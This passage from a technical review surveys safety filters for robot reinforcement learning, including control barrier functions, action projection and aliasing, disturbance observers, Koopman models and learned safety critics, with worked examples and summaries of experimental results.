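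Both experiments were simulations, in which the filter had direct access to the state. On a real robot, the filter relies on estimates from sensors, so a barrier can fail even when no learning is involved. *"Provably Safe" in the Wild* tested a barrier controller outdoors on a quadrotor with an onboard computer and cameras to estimate its state. The quadrotor failed to stay safe in 4 of 16 flights.

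## From 2020: does filtering the robot's actions help or harm its learning?

A safety filter protects a robot while it learns, but also changes the data the robot learns from. When the robot is 0.3 m from a wall, the filter allows at most 0.6 m/s. Whether the policy proposes 0.7 m/s or 1.0 m/s, the robot drives at 0.6 m/s, ends up in the same place and earns the same reward. The rewards therefore give the learning algorithm no signal that 0.7 m/s is closer to a permitted speed than 1.0 m/s.

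This does no harm if 0.6 m/s is the best speed. But if the robot has to dock with a charger on the wall, the reward might be highest at 0.4 m/s. Most algorithms for continuous actions improve the policy in small steps towards actions that earn more reward. Lowering the proposal from 1.0 to 0.95 m/s changes nothing, so the policy can stay at 1.0 indefinitely. Random exploration helps only near the limit. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, about 16% of proposals fall below 0.6 and provide new information when their mean is 0.7, but only about one in 30,000 does when their mean is 1.0.

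Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. It affects every filter that replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one (projection). RL-CBF addressed it by adding past corrections to the policy, and researchers have developed several other remedies since 2020.

### How projection biases learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) analyses what goes wrong when the learning algorithm ignores the filter. It starts with Q-learning, which estimates a function Q, the expected sum of rewards after taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally from then on. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q. If the filter forbids that action, the nearest permitted action may be a poor substitute.

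Suppose the robot is following a painted line that meets the wall at 45 degrees. Let v₁ be its speed towards the wall and v₂ its speed along the wall. To stay on the line it must keep the two equal, and it would like both to be 1.0 m/s. In the present state, let

Q = −(v₁ − 1)² − 10(v₁ − v₂)²

while the filter requires v₁ ≤ 0.6.

| Action | v₁ | v₂ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without the filter | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
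| The same action after projection | 0.6 | 1.0 | −1.76 |
| Best permitted action | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.16 |

Projection reduces the robot's speed towards the wall but not its speed along the wall, so the robot leaves the line. The best permitted action reduces both speeds.

The remedy is to choose the permitted action with the highest Q instead of projecting. The algorithm must apply the same restriction when it updates Q, because each update uses the value of the best next action. As another reason for the restriction, Gros and colleagues note that a filtered robot never executes forbidden actions. Its Q estimates for them therefore rest on no data, and one of these actions may have the highest estimate by accident. The drawback is that maximizing a neural network over the permitted actions is generally much harder computationally than projecting onto flat limits, which is a quadratic program.

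Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In deterministic ones, the policy outputs one action per state, and a second network, the *critic*, estimates Q. The algorithm changes the policy's output in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. In the example, the robot executes (0.6, 1.0), where the slope of Q is 8.8 in v₁ and −8 in v₂. An algorithm that ignores the filter would therefore raise the proposed v₁ above 1.0. That has no effect in this state, but it can worsen the actions in other states, because the same network weights determine them.

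The correct gradient contains an extra matrix M:

∇J = E[ ∇π · M · ∇Q ]

where J is the expected sum of rewards and ∇π describes how the policy's output depends on its weights. For flat limits, M deletes the part of the slope that is perpendicular to the limit. In the example it turns (8.8, −8) into (0, −8), so the algorithm only lowers v₂. Eventually the policy proposes (1.0, 0.6) and the robot executes (0.6, 0.6), the best permitted action.

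Many algorithms instead draw actions at random from a probability distribution and make the rewarding ones more likely. Projection moves all the forbidden draws onto the edge of the permitted region, where they pile up and have no ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues prove that the algorithm can avoid this difficulty by computing the change in probability for the action it drew, while judging that action by the rewards that followed the executed one. They illustrate this on one simulated two-dimensional system, without running a biased version for comparison. They do not estimate how much the bias reduces performance, and say that it depends on the problem.

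### Which action to store

A learning program normally stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. With a filter, it can store either the proposed or the executed action.

If the learning algorithm stores the proposed action, the filter becomes part of the robot's surroundings. The algorithm needs no changes, and for randomly drawn actions this is the unbiased method that Gros and colleagues derived. The drawback is aliasing. An accurate critic assigns the same value to every proposed speed from 0.6 m/s upwards, so within that range it gives the policy no direction in which to improve.

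If the algorithm stores the executed action, the critic learns the value of driving at 0.6 m/s correctly but gets no data about higher speeds. It has to extrapolate their values, and if its estimates are too high, the policy keeps proposing forbidden speeds.

*On-policy* algorithms don't allow this choice, because they assume that the stored actions came from the current policy. Suppose the policy draws speeds around a mean of 1.0 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1. The update for each draw u is proportional to (u − 1.0)/0.01, which is −10 for 0.9 and +10 for 1.1. Both draws earn the same reward, so their effects cancel. If the program stores 0.6 instead, the factor is −40 every time. Each step then pushes the mean strongly towards 0.6 if the reward was better than expected, and away from it if worse.

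*Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose, so they can use either record or both. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmark, compares versions labeled "naive", "safe action" and "both", and one that adds a penalty for corrections.

### Penalizing corrections

The penalty is the most common cure for aliasing. The program subtracts from each reward an amount that grows with the filter's correction:

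r − w‖u_p − u‖²

where u_p is the proposed action, u is the executed action and w is a weight. With w = 1, a proposal of 1.0 m/s at the wall costs 0.16 and one of 0.7 m/s costs 0.01. The two proposals no longer earn the same, and the policy moves towards the limit. Once its proposals are permitted, the penalty is zero and the ordinary reward can guide it to the docking speed of 0.4 m/s.

A fixed penalty for every intervention would not do this, because the penalty would be the same for 0.7 and 1.0 m/s. Penalizing collisions would not help either, since the filter prevents them.

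### A drone trained with a filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effects of three changes to training, separately and together: filtering the robot's actions, penalizing actions that the filter corrected, and starting each run from a state that the filter had confirmed as safe.

The last change deals with starting states from which no action can prevent a violation, as with the robot whose brakes were too weak to stop it before the wall. The program draws a random starting state and runs the filter on it. If the filter finds no safe action, the program draws another state.

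The filter was a *model predictive safety filter*, not a control barrier function. At every step, it uses a model of the drone to look for the sequence of actions closest to the policy's proposal that respects all limits and ends in a set of states where a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe. It then executes the first action of that sequence. In the simulations, each sequence was 20 steps long. This kind of filter doesn't require a function h, but it needs more computation during flight. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that the three changes would work equally well with a CBF, which could run much faster, but they did not test one.

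In simulation, a Crazyflie 2.0 drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is on-policy, so the program stored the proposed actions. The drone earned up to 1 point at each of the 250 steps, depending on its distance from the reference path. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained five policies with each combination of the three changes and tested them, with the filter on, from 100 safe starting states.

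All three changes together gave the highest reward, the quickest learning and the fewest violations during training. Policies trained with filtering and safe starts reached 80% of their final reward ten times faster than policies trained without any of the changes, and passed 200 points with 2.5 times fewer steps. However, each training step took about five times as long to compute with all three changes, so reaching 200 points in the simulator would take about twice as long with the filter as without it. Needing fewer steps helps more on a physical robot, where flight time and wear matter more than computing time.

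Filtering has a smaller advantage over a better baseline. Policies trained without a filter but with a fixed penalty for each violation came within 2.0% of the best filtered policy's reward, while policies trained with neither were 7.3% behind. The speedup from filtering was also smaller against the penalized policies, at a factor of seven for reaching 80% of the final reward and 1.8 for reaching 200 points.

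| Training method | Share of training steps with a violation |
|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 67.0% |
| All three changes | 0.22% |

The first two figures are high partly because the reference path itself crosses the limits and runs continued after a violation. The last figure is above zero because the filter treated the limits as soft, using slack variables like those in RL-CBF. At 50 steps per second, 0.22% means an average of one step in violation every nine seconds of flight. That is a large reduction, but the remaining violations would be unacceptable if the limit represented a wall.

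In these tests, policies trained without the filter earned less reward when it was switched on. They kept driving the drone toward the limits, and the filter's repeated corrections made it oscillate. Policies trained with the filter earned as much reward or more with it on as with it off. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, every policy violated the limits, including those that had been penalized for corrections throughout training.

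For the physical tests, they trained policies in a simulator that included the drone's own software, with randomly varied physics and added noise. They then flew each policy five times on a real Crazyflie 2.0 with the filter running. The drone had to complete two figures-of-eight in 15 seconds. The policies trained with all three changes earned up to 20% more reward than those trained with no filter or penalty, and their commands changed up to 35% less abruptly. Compared with policies trained with a violation penalty of 1, they earned only up to 1.5% more reward, and their commands changed 7% more abruptly.

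These flights tested sim-to-real transfer with a run-time filter, not safe learning on a physical drone. They show that training a policy with a filter makes it work better with one in real flight. The filter's guarantee was weaker on the real drone. It holds only if the model's error stays below a known bound. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors of up to 0.127, but they considered the largest ones outliers and set the bound at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations.

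### Differentiating through the filter

Another approach builds the filter into the policy. A quadratic program's solution usually changes smoothly with its inputs, so software can calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. The learning algorithm can then adjust the policy according to its effect on the executed action. For flat limits, the derivative of the filter is the matrix M of Gros and colleagues, so this method applies their correction automatically.

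*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) did this with a CBF. As in RL-CBF, a Gaussian process estimates the model's error. But the filter uses the continuous-time barrier condition, so it remains a quadratic program even with round obstacles.

They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy learning algorithm that draws actions at random and adds a bonus to the reward for keeping them varied. In their version, the critic evaluates executed actions, and the policy's updates pass through the filter. They also used the learned model to generate short artificial runs for training. They compared the method with SAC behind an ordinary filter, and with a version that also had RL-CBF's network for imitating past corrections. All tests were in simulation, with ten training runs per method.

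In the first test, a wheeled robot on a slope had to reach a goal among circular obstacles. All the methods found a good policy. Differentiating through the filter helped only slightly, while the artificial data helped more. Emam and colleagues explain that the filter's corrections vary smoothly around a circular obstacle, so a critic can learn their effect from data alone.

The second test adapted the line of cars from the RL-CBF study. The filter could make the controlled car brake or accelerate sharply, and differentiating through it made learning much faster, even without artificial data. With the ordinary filter, several training runs never produced a useful policy. No safety violations occurred in either test, so the filters differed only in how well the policy could learn with them.

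Emam and colleagues also found a less obvious problem with filtering. Because the filter steers the robot around the obstacles in its training room, the critic learns low values for the places near them, and those values are wrong in a room with different obstacles. Their modular version addresses this by computing the value of later steps as if the filter would not intervene. The filter still acts on the robot throughout training, so training remains as safe as before.

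They tested the trained policies in 200 new layouts each, with a filter that took account of the new obstacles:

| Training method | Wheeled robot: goals reached | Two-dimensional drone: goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles and no filter | 81% | 87% |
| Ordinary filter | 21% | 34% |
| Differentiable filter | 17% | 52% |
| Differentiable filter, modular version | 63% | 69% |

A policy can therefore learn safely behind a filter and still be of little use once the obstacles move. Training in an empty space gave the best results, but while this is possible in a simulator, it rarely is for a robot that has to learn in the place where it operates.

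Markgraf and colleagues compared treating the filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy, both in theory and in simulation. They proved that the best achievable reward is the same either way. For some on-policy algorithms that draw actions at random, every update is also the same. For deterministic policies, aliasing harms learning at a different point in each arrangement.

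If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the critic becomes flat beyond the limit, but in practice its errors can leave enough slope for the policy to move. If the filter is part of the policy, the derivative perpendicular to the limit is exactly zero at every forbidden proposal, however inaccurate the critic is. Differentiating through the filter removes the bias, but because of this zero derivative it cannot bring the docking robot's proposed speed down from 1.0 to 0.4 m/s.

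Their experiments covered a pendulum, a drone, a robot navigating around obstacles, and a building's energy system. The filters used precomputed safe sets or collision constraints instead of CBFs. With TD3, a deterministic algorithm, plain differentiation did clearly worse than an ordinary filter on every task but the pendulum, because several training runs failed to converge. This doesn't contradict the results of Emam and colleagues, who used SAC. That algorithm draws its actions at random, and Markgraf and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

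Adding penalties fixed the differentiable version. The simplest penalty adds the squared correction to the policy's training objective, but it can only move a proposed action to the edge of the permitted region. Markgraf and colleagues added a second critic that estimates the sum of all future corrections. This critic can move proposed actions into the interior, which helped on the tasks where safe behaviour also earns high reward. On the obstacle course, where the best path runs close to the obstacles, the simple penalty did better.

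On each task, at least one of the repaired versions matched or beat an ordinary filter with a penalty on the reward, but the repaired versions took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Penalties slightly lowered the reward of the algorithm that draws actions at random on the obstacle course, and a large penalty weight could make the ordinary filtered policy much worse on the pendulum. An ordinary filter with a small penalty therefore seems a sensible first choice, with differentiation as an option for tasks where the filter intervenes abruptly.

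### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not lower the reward a robot can eventually reach, provided the filter is permissive enough.

Their theorem concerns the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, with probability 1. A *perfect* filter for this set leaves an action unchanged if the action cannot take the robot out of the set, and otherwise replaces it with one that has this property. The theorem also assumes that:

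- every training run starts inside the set
- the rewards are bounded
- the robot's dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time

Under these assumptions, the robot never fails during training, whatever the learning algorithm does. If the algorithm converges on ordinary problems of this type, it also converges with the filter. If the trained policy comes within ε of the best reward achievable with the filter, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best reward any safe policy can achieve.

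The proof compares two equations for the value V of a state. With the filter, the learner looks for the best proposal:

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] }

where φ(s, a) is the action that the filter executes and s′ is the state it leads to. Without the filter, an ideal safe learner would look for the best safe action:

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }

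A perfect filter maps the set of all proposals onto exactly the set of safe actions, so both maxima are over the same actions and the two equations are the same. Because future rewards are discounted by the factor γ, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best achievable value is the same in both cases. Aliasing, where several proposals lead to the same executed action, does not affect this argument because duplicates do not change a maximum.

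This agrees with the analysis by Gros and colleagues. The loss in the painted-line example occurred because the robot had learned the best action without a filter. If it had learned with the filter in place, it would have found that slowing down along the wall earns more reward.

The version Oh and colleagues published in 2026 includes tests in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks. A small car had to either reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly along a circle inside a square wall. Oh and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how safe each state was, along with a fallback policy for avoiding danger, and built their filters from these rather than from CBFs. One filter relied on the network's estimate alone. The other simulated the car taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could stop safely.

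With the simulating filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task. With the filter that used only the network's estimate, it had some violations, but fewer than with either unfiltered method, one of which was a constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. Both filtered versions earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle, where the car earns reward for speed near the wall, it also learned faster and reached a higher final reward with the simulating filter.

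The violation counts cover only the 100,000 to 150,000 steps in which the car learned its task. Training the fallback policy took another 2 million steps in the simulator. The filter that had no violations also had to simulate up to 100 steps ahead for each action, and a physical robot would need a very accurate model to do this.

### What the theorem leaves open

A typical CBF filter is stricter than the theorem's perfect filter. At 0.3 m from the wall, with α at 2 per second, it forbids driving toward the wall at 0.9 m/s. A robot that can stop instantly could safely drive at that speed for another 0.1 s, so a perfect filter would allow it. For a stricter filter, the same proof shows only that learning can reach the best reward among the policies the filter permits.

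The difference can be large. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1.0 m/s has to drive from 0.5 m to 0.1 m from the wall. At full speed this takes 0.4 s. With α at 2 per second, the distance after t seconds cannot fall below 0.5e^(−2t) m, so the trip takes at least 0.8 s, however long the robot trains. With α at 5 it takes 0.44 s. The theorem thus supports making filters as permissive as the model's accuracy allows, but a cautious filter can still limit the robot's performance.

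It also does not cover filters that change during training, such as those of RL-CBF and of Emam and colleagues, whose error bars shrink as data accumulate. It describes only the end of learning; Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work, and deep neural networks generally have no proof of convergence at all. Aliasing can still slow a robot's learning or leave it with a poor policy after any realistic amount of training, as it did in the experiments with TD3.

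### Filters that leave a robot stuck

A filter can also create new places where a robot gets stuck. Suppose the goal is 2 m from the centre of a round pillar with a radius of 0.5 m, and the robot is directly on the opposite side of the pillar from the goal. The policy's action is to drive straight towards the goal. At the surface of the pillar, all of the robot's speed is towards the pillar, so the filter removes all of it. The robot stays safe but stops 2.5 m from its goal.

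If the policy always heads straight for the goal, this resting point is unstable. A slight push to one side leaves some speed along the surface, and the robot slides around the pillar. But suppose the policy corrects sideways errors more strongly than it drives forward, so that the proposed velocity is −k₁ times the forward distance to the goal and −k₂ times the sideways distance. Near the resting point, the speed along the surface is then proportional to

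k₁ × 2.5 − k₂ × 0.5

with a positive value carrying the robot away from the resting point. If k₂ is more than five times k₁, the value is negative, and the robot slides back after every small push. A policy that reaches the goal from anywhere in an empty room would then get stuck behind the pillar. A count of safety violations would not reveal the problem, since h never becomes negative.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that CBF filters can cause such unwanted resting points. The filters can also make a robot circle forever or move ever further away, even when the controller alone would always reach its goal. Around a single obstacle, a linear controller with a CBF filter always has at least one unwanted resting point. At best, the designer can ensure that there is only one and that it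 is unstable.

Chen and colleagues therefore optimize the controller and the filter together. Their program simulates the filtered robot from many starting points and measures its distance from the goal, along the way and at the end. It then adjusts the controller, the constant α and how the filter measures the size of a correction. After every adjustment, the controller must still be able to bring the robot to the goal in an empty room. Unlike a reinforcement learning algorithm, the program uses a known model of the robot to calculate the effect of each adjustment.

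They tried the method on a simulated point in a plane that moves at whatever velocity the filter picks:

| Permitted area | Unwanted resting points before | Unwanted resting points after |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disc | 2, of which 1 stable | None observed |
| Around one round obstacle | 1, stable | 1, apparently unstable |
| Between five elliptical obstacles and outer walls | 4, of which 3 stable | Only unstable ones |

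After the optimization, the robot reached the goal from every starting point Chen and colleagues sampled, without leaving the permitted area. Their method applies to linear systems with linear controllers, and they leave nonlinear ones to future work, so it doesn't cover a neural network policy on a walking robot. Such a policy can still learn to avoid getting stuck if it trains with the filter on, because standing still behind a pillar earns little reward.

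## From 2021: barriers when the model is wrong or missing

A filter can solve its optimization problem correctly at every step and still let the robot crash. This happens when h doesn't account for the motors' limits, or when the model predicts the wrong effect for an action. Since 2021, some researchers have corrected the model with data from the moving robot, while others have trained neural networks to recognize dangerous actions instead of using a model.

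### A barrier that the brakes can obey

Suppose a robot is 1 m from a wall, h is its distance to the wall, and α is 2 per second. A filter that assumes the robot can change velocity instantly allows it to approach at 2 m/s. If the robot's brakes can slow it by only 1 m/s every second, it needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from 1 m away, it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s.

The filter requires the robot to reduce its speed in proportion to the remaining distance. At speed v, this takes a deceleration of αv, which is 4 m/s² at the start. Brakes of 1 m/s² are enough only if α times the top speed is at most 1 m/s². For a top speed of 2 m/s, α must be 0.5 per second or less. Lowering α this far makes the simple filter safe but also makes the robot slow. Even at α = 0.5 per second, the filter allows only 0.5 m/s at 1 m from the wall, although the robot could stop in time from 1.4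 m/s.

A better solution, as with the lane-keeping car in the first section, is to subtract the braking distance from the distance d, which gives h = d − v²/2 for these brakes. Let U be the set of actions that the motors can carry out. A function h is a *valid* barrier if no state with h ≥ 0 is a collision and, in every such state,

max over u in U of dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The new h passes this test. Under full braking, d and v²/2 shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant, which satisfies the condition wherever h is zero or more.

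A designer can check on paper that h is valid for one robot and one wall. Finding a valid h is much harder for a humanoid or a drone with limited thrust, and an invalid h removes the guarantee even if the model is perfect.

### Estimating the model's error as the robot moves

The Gaussian-process filters of 2017 to 2019 had to collect data before their error bars shrank. A *disturbance observer* instead estimates the model's current total error, whether it comes from wind, a wrong mass or a slippery floor.

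The observer runs the model alongside the robot and compares the predicted state x̂ with the measured state x. Between updates, the prediction follows

dx̂/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d̂ − a(x̂ − x)

where f and g are the model, d̂ is the current estimate of the error and a is a positive constant. At the end of each sampling period T, the observer sets

d̂ = −a(x̂ − x) / (e^(aT) − 1).

Suppose a sloping floor makes a velocity-controlled robot drift towards a wall at an extra 0.3 m/s. With a = 1 per second, T = 0.01 s and a first estimate of zero, the prediction is 3 mm behind the robot after one period, and the formula gives a drift estimate of 0.297 m/s. At 0.3 m from the wall, with α = 2 per second, the robot's speed towards the wall must not exceed 0.6 m/s. A filter without the observer allows a command of 0.6 m/s, so the robot moves at 0.9 m/s. The corrected filter subtracts the estimated drift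 and a margin for error in the estimate. With a margin of 0.02 m/s, it allows a command of 0.283 m/s, so the robot moves at 0.583 m/s, just within the limit.

In *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022) used this filter in reinforcement learning. They can calculate the margin in advance from two known numbers, the size of the disturbance at one state and a limit on how fast it varies between states. The margin goes to zero as the sampling period does. They found the calculated margin very cautious and suggest using simulation to find a smaller one, but part of the proof then no longer holds.

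They compared it with a Gaussian-process filter of the RL-CBF type on two simulated robots. A wheeled robot on slippery ground had no violations with the observer, while the Gaussian-process version had a violation rate of 12% in its first 50 training episodes. The other robot was a drone that moved in a vertical plane and had to stay within 0.85 m of a central point:

| Training episodes | Violation rate, observer | Violation rate, Gaussian process | Violation rate, Gaussian process with a pre-trained policy |
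|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 15.8% | 91.4% | 30.8% |
| 501–1,000 | 2.6% | 79.6% | 22.8% |
| 1,001–1,500 | 0.2% | 59.8% | 20.0% |
| 1,501–2,000 | 0.0% | 40.4% | 7.8% |

The Gaussian process was a weak baseline. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan themselves argue that RL-CBF calculates its error bars incorrectly and can make them too narrow when data are scarce. The observer's 15.8% has a different cause. Cheng and colleagues chose h by intuition, from the drone's distance to the boundary, although each rotor could produce at most 2 N of thrust. They acknowledge that this h may not be a valid barrier under that limit, in which case the guarantee of zero violations does not hold.

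An observer also has trouble when the model is badly wrong, because it has to track the model's error and the wind together and converges slowly. In *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024) used a neural network to learn the part of the error that depends on the state and action, and an observer to estimate the rest.

They first tested the combination on two simulated robots, Point and Car, from the Safety Gym benchmark. The robots had to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes among obstacles. The robots' models contained errors of 50%, and a wind kept changing direction. The combination earned the highest reward on every task, ahead of filters that used only the network or only the observer.

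The physical test used an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. It had to drive back and forth between two points in a 4.2 m square arena, around a forbidden disc with a radius of 0.8 m. Because the battery was too small for training from scratch, Kalaria and colleagues first trained a policy in a simulator to reach the points without hitting the walls. The policy then learned to avoid the disc on the real car, with ten minutes of driving per method.

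| Filter on the physical car | Average trip time, last 5 minutes | Time steps in violation per trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.42 s | 146.1 |
| Learned network only | 3.42 s | 7.33 |
| Observer only | 3.47 s | 2.60 |
| Both | 3.37 s | 2.07 |

The learning took place on a physical robot, and the filter removed almost 99% of the violations, but the car still entered the forbidden zone for about two time steps per trip. Kalaria and colleagues' barrier condition corrects for the estimated disturbance but subtracts no margin for error in the estimate. The experiment is good evidence for using an observer, but the evidence for adding the network is weak because the difference between the last two rows is small and the researchers report no spread over repeated runs.

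### Koopman models and misleading data

Another way to keep a model is to make it linear. A *Koopman model* replaces the state x with a longer list z of quantities calculated from x, chosen so that z changes almost linearly. Suppose a vehicle's speed follows v′ = 0.9v and its tilt follows q′ = 0.5q + v². The square makes the second rule nonlinear. If the list includes v² as a quantity of its own, which follows (v²)′ = 0.81v², all three rules are linear. Actions complicate this. If v′ = 0.9v + u, then the new v² contains the terms u² and vu, so the linear model

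z′ ≈ Az + Bu

is only an approximation. Its advantage is that a barrier that is linear in z gives a quadratic program, even for a nonlinear robot in discrete time.

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) studies how to allow for the approximation error. Researchers usually set a safety margin ρ large enough to cover 95% of the errors in held-out data. The filter then requires the predicted h to exceed its usual limit by ρ.

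The margin covered 94 to 96% of the errors on new episodes from the policy that had collected the data. It covered far fewer on policies trained by reinforcement learning. The median was 31% for a simulated drone following a path in three dimensions, and the margin covered 3% for the worst drone policy on any task.

The cause was the data, which they had collected by running an already trained policy and adding a little random noise to its actions. The actions therefore depended almost entirely on the state. Suppose the true rule is x′ = x + u and the policy always chooses u = −0.5x. Every measurement then fits x′ = x + u, but it also fits x′ = 0.5x, where the action has no effect, and x′ = −u, where it has the opposite effect. A model fitted to such data predicts well until a new policy chooses different actions. In one drone model, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed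 were off by 37%, 352%, 92% and −238%, so one motor appeared to push the wrong way.

Increasing the margin did not solve this. When Kushwaha and Biron recalculated it with data from a new policy, it grew by a factor of 5 to 13, and for the altitude limits it used up much or all of the correction the motors could make in one step. Adding more noise during data collection worked better. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.02–0.05 to 0.3 increased median coverage on the drone tasks to 88–96%.

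It stayed at 64% and 53% for two simulated running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, probably because the model could not represent feet hitting the ground. For both, the program adjusted the margin throughout training, raising it when an error exceeded the margin and lowering it slightly otherwise. Walker broke its speed limit on 31.9% of steps after training with a fixed margin, compared with 2.4% with the adjusted margin.

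### Certifying the finished controller

Because the margin depends on the policy and the policy depends on the margin, Kushwaha and Biron propose testing the finished combination directly. The engineer first fixes an acceptable risk r per episode, an error probability δ, a number of episodes n and a list of margins from large to small. Then the procedure is:

1. Run n new episodes with the first margin and count the unsafe ones, k.
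2. Calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer unsafe episodes if the true risk were r.
3. If this probability is at most δ, the margin passes, and the next smaller one gets its own n episodes.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last margin that passed.

The probability that this procedure certifies a controller with a risk above r is at most δ. It can make that mistake only if it passes the first margin on the list whose risk exceeds r, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof needs no assumption about the model. With r and δ both at 5%, a margin passes with at most 8 unsafe episodes in 300. Even a controller that is never unsafe needs 59 episodes to pass, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. With r at 0.1%, it would need almost 3,000.

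The certificate covers one fixed policy with one fixed filter, under the conditions of the test. It doesn't cover training, when the policy keeps changing, or limits that the designer hasn't declared. On six simulated tasks with a cart-pole and drones, policies trained with the off-policy algorithm SAC and the Koopman filter never broke a limit that the filter protected. On the two three-dimensional drone tasks, they broke other limits on 6.3% and 12.6% of steps until a constrained learning algorithm was used to handle those limits.

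Of the 80 policies trained with the filter on these tasks and the running tasks, 68 received a certificate, and none of them exceeded the 5% risk in 200 further episodes. Reward fell sharply on the running tasks. Walker's average went from 2,546 to 318, largely because the certified margin made it move slowly.

Two failures show the limits of the filter itself. When the simulated drone was 5% heavier than expected, it broke its altitude limit in every episode of both three-dimensional tasks. Replacing the Koopman model with the benchmark's exact model of the normal drone did not help, because the extra weight used up half of the thrust reserve. In a narrow corridor, a wheeled robot had to turn before it could move away from a wall. Because the filter checked only one step ahead, it could not plan the turn, and 26% of episodes were unsafe.

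All of these results come from simulation. They replace the results in the first two versions of the paper, which reported 96.8% fewer violations on a drone task and formal safety without loss of performance. Kushwaha and Biron withdrew both claims after an audit. The benchmark software had started many episodes outside the drone's angle limit, and the path the drone was supposed to follow broke the speed limit on 41% of its steps.

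### Learning how dangerous an action is

A robot can also learn its barrier from experience. Define the *harm* of a state as m = −h, so that it is positive where the robot is unsafe and grows with the severity. A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates the function

D(s, a) = the smallest possible peak harm after taking action a in state s

where "smallest possible" means that the robot acts as safely as it can from the next step on. An action is safe if D is zero or less.

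Suppose the robot with weak brakes is 1 m from the wall, moving towards it at 1 m/s, and holds each action for half a second.

| Action for 0.5 s | Distance afterwards | Speed afterwards | Distance still needed to stop | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 0.625 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.125 m | −0.5 m |
| Keep speed | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m | 0 m |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 0.375 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.125 m | 0.75 m |

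After the third action the robot has not touched the wall, but it can no longer avoid it. The table uses a known braking limit. A learning program can find the same values from recorded steps, because D satisfies a Bellman equation, which links the value of one step to that of the next:

D(s, a) = max{ m(s), min over a′ of D(s′, a′) }

The peak harm from now on is the larger of the present harm and the lowest peak the robot can still achieve from the next state s′. This equation takes the maximum harm over time instead of adding up rewards as the ordinary Bellman equation does. Each recorded step supplies s, a and s′, so the program needs no formula for the robot's motion. A filter based on D needs none at run time either, because D takes the action as an input.

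He, Shi and colleagues (2025) connected this to barriers in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*. They proved that any function that solves the equation exactly, and is zero or less for at least one state and action, defines a set of states that the robot can stay in forever. The second condition excludes useless solutions, such as a function with the same large positive value everywhere, which would forbid every action. The true D is the smallest solution and gives the largest safe set. He, Shi and colleagues stress that a critic trained by reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, because nothing limits its error.

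Training often adds a further error on purpose. The undiscounted equation need not converge when a neural network approximates D, so programs commonly use a discounted target,

(1 − γ)m(s) + γ max{ m(s), min over a′ of D(s′, a′) }.

Discounting gives distant danger less weight. Suppose the harm stays at −1 for 50 steps and then unavoidably rises to 0.1. The correct value at the start is 0.1, which means the state is unsafe. With γ at 0.99, the discounted value is −0.33, so even a critic that had learned its target perfectly would classify the state as safe.

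### FAITH

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, built a complete method on such a critic at MIT and Amazon. It trains four networks:

- The safety critic estimates D with the discounted target.
- A backup policy looks for the action with the lowest D, which replaces the minimum in the Bellman equation.
- A filter network takes the state and the proposed action and outputs the executed action.
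- The task policy proposes actions and learns only from the task's reward.

The first three learn from a large store of past steps, including unsafe ones. The task policy learns with PPO, which treats the filter as part of the robot's environment. The backup policy controls the robot during some training runs, so the critic's training data also includes the results of the actions it rates safest.

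The filter network replaces the quadratic program. Its training minimizes

‖u − u_p‖² + λ · max{ 0, D(s, u) + margin }

where u_p is the proposed action and u the executed one. The first term keeps corrections small, and the second penalizes danger. If λ is too low, the filter stops short of a safe action. Where D falls steadily with a slope g as the action changes, the filter never makes a correction larger than λg/2, because beyond that point the first term grows faster than the second shrinks.

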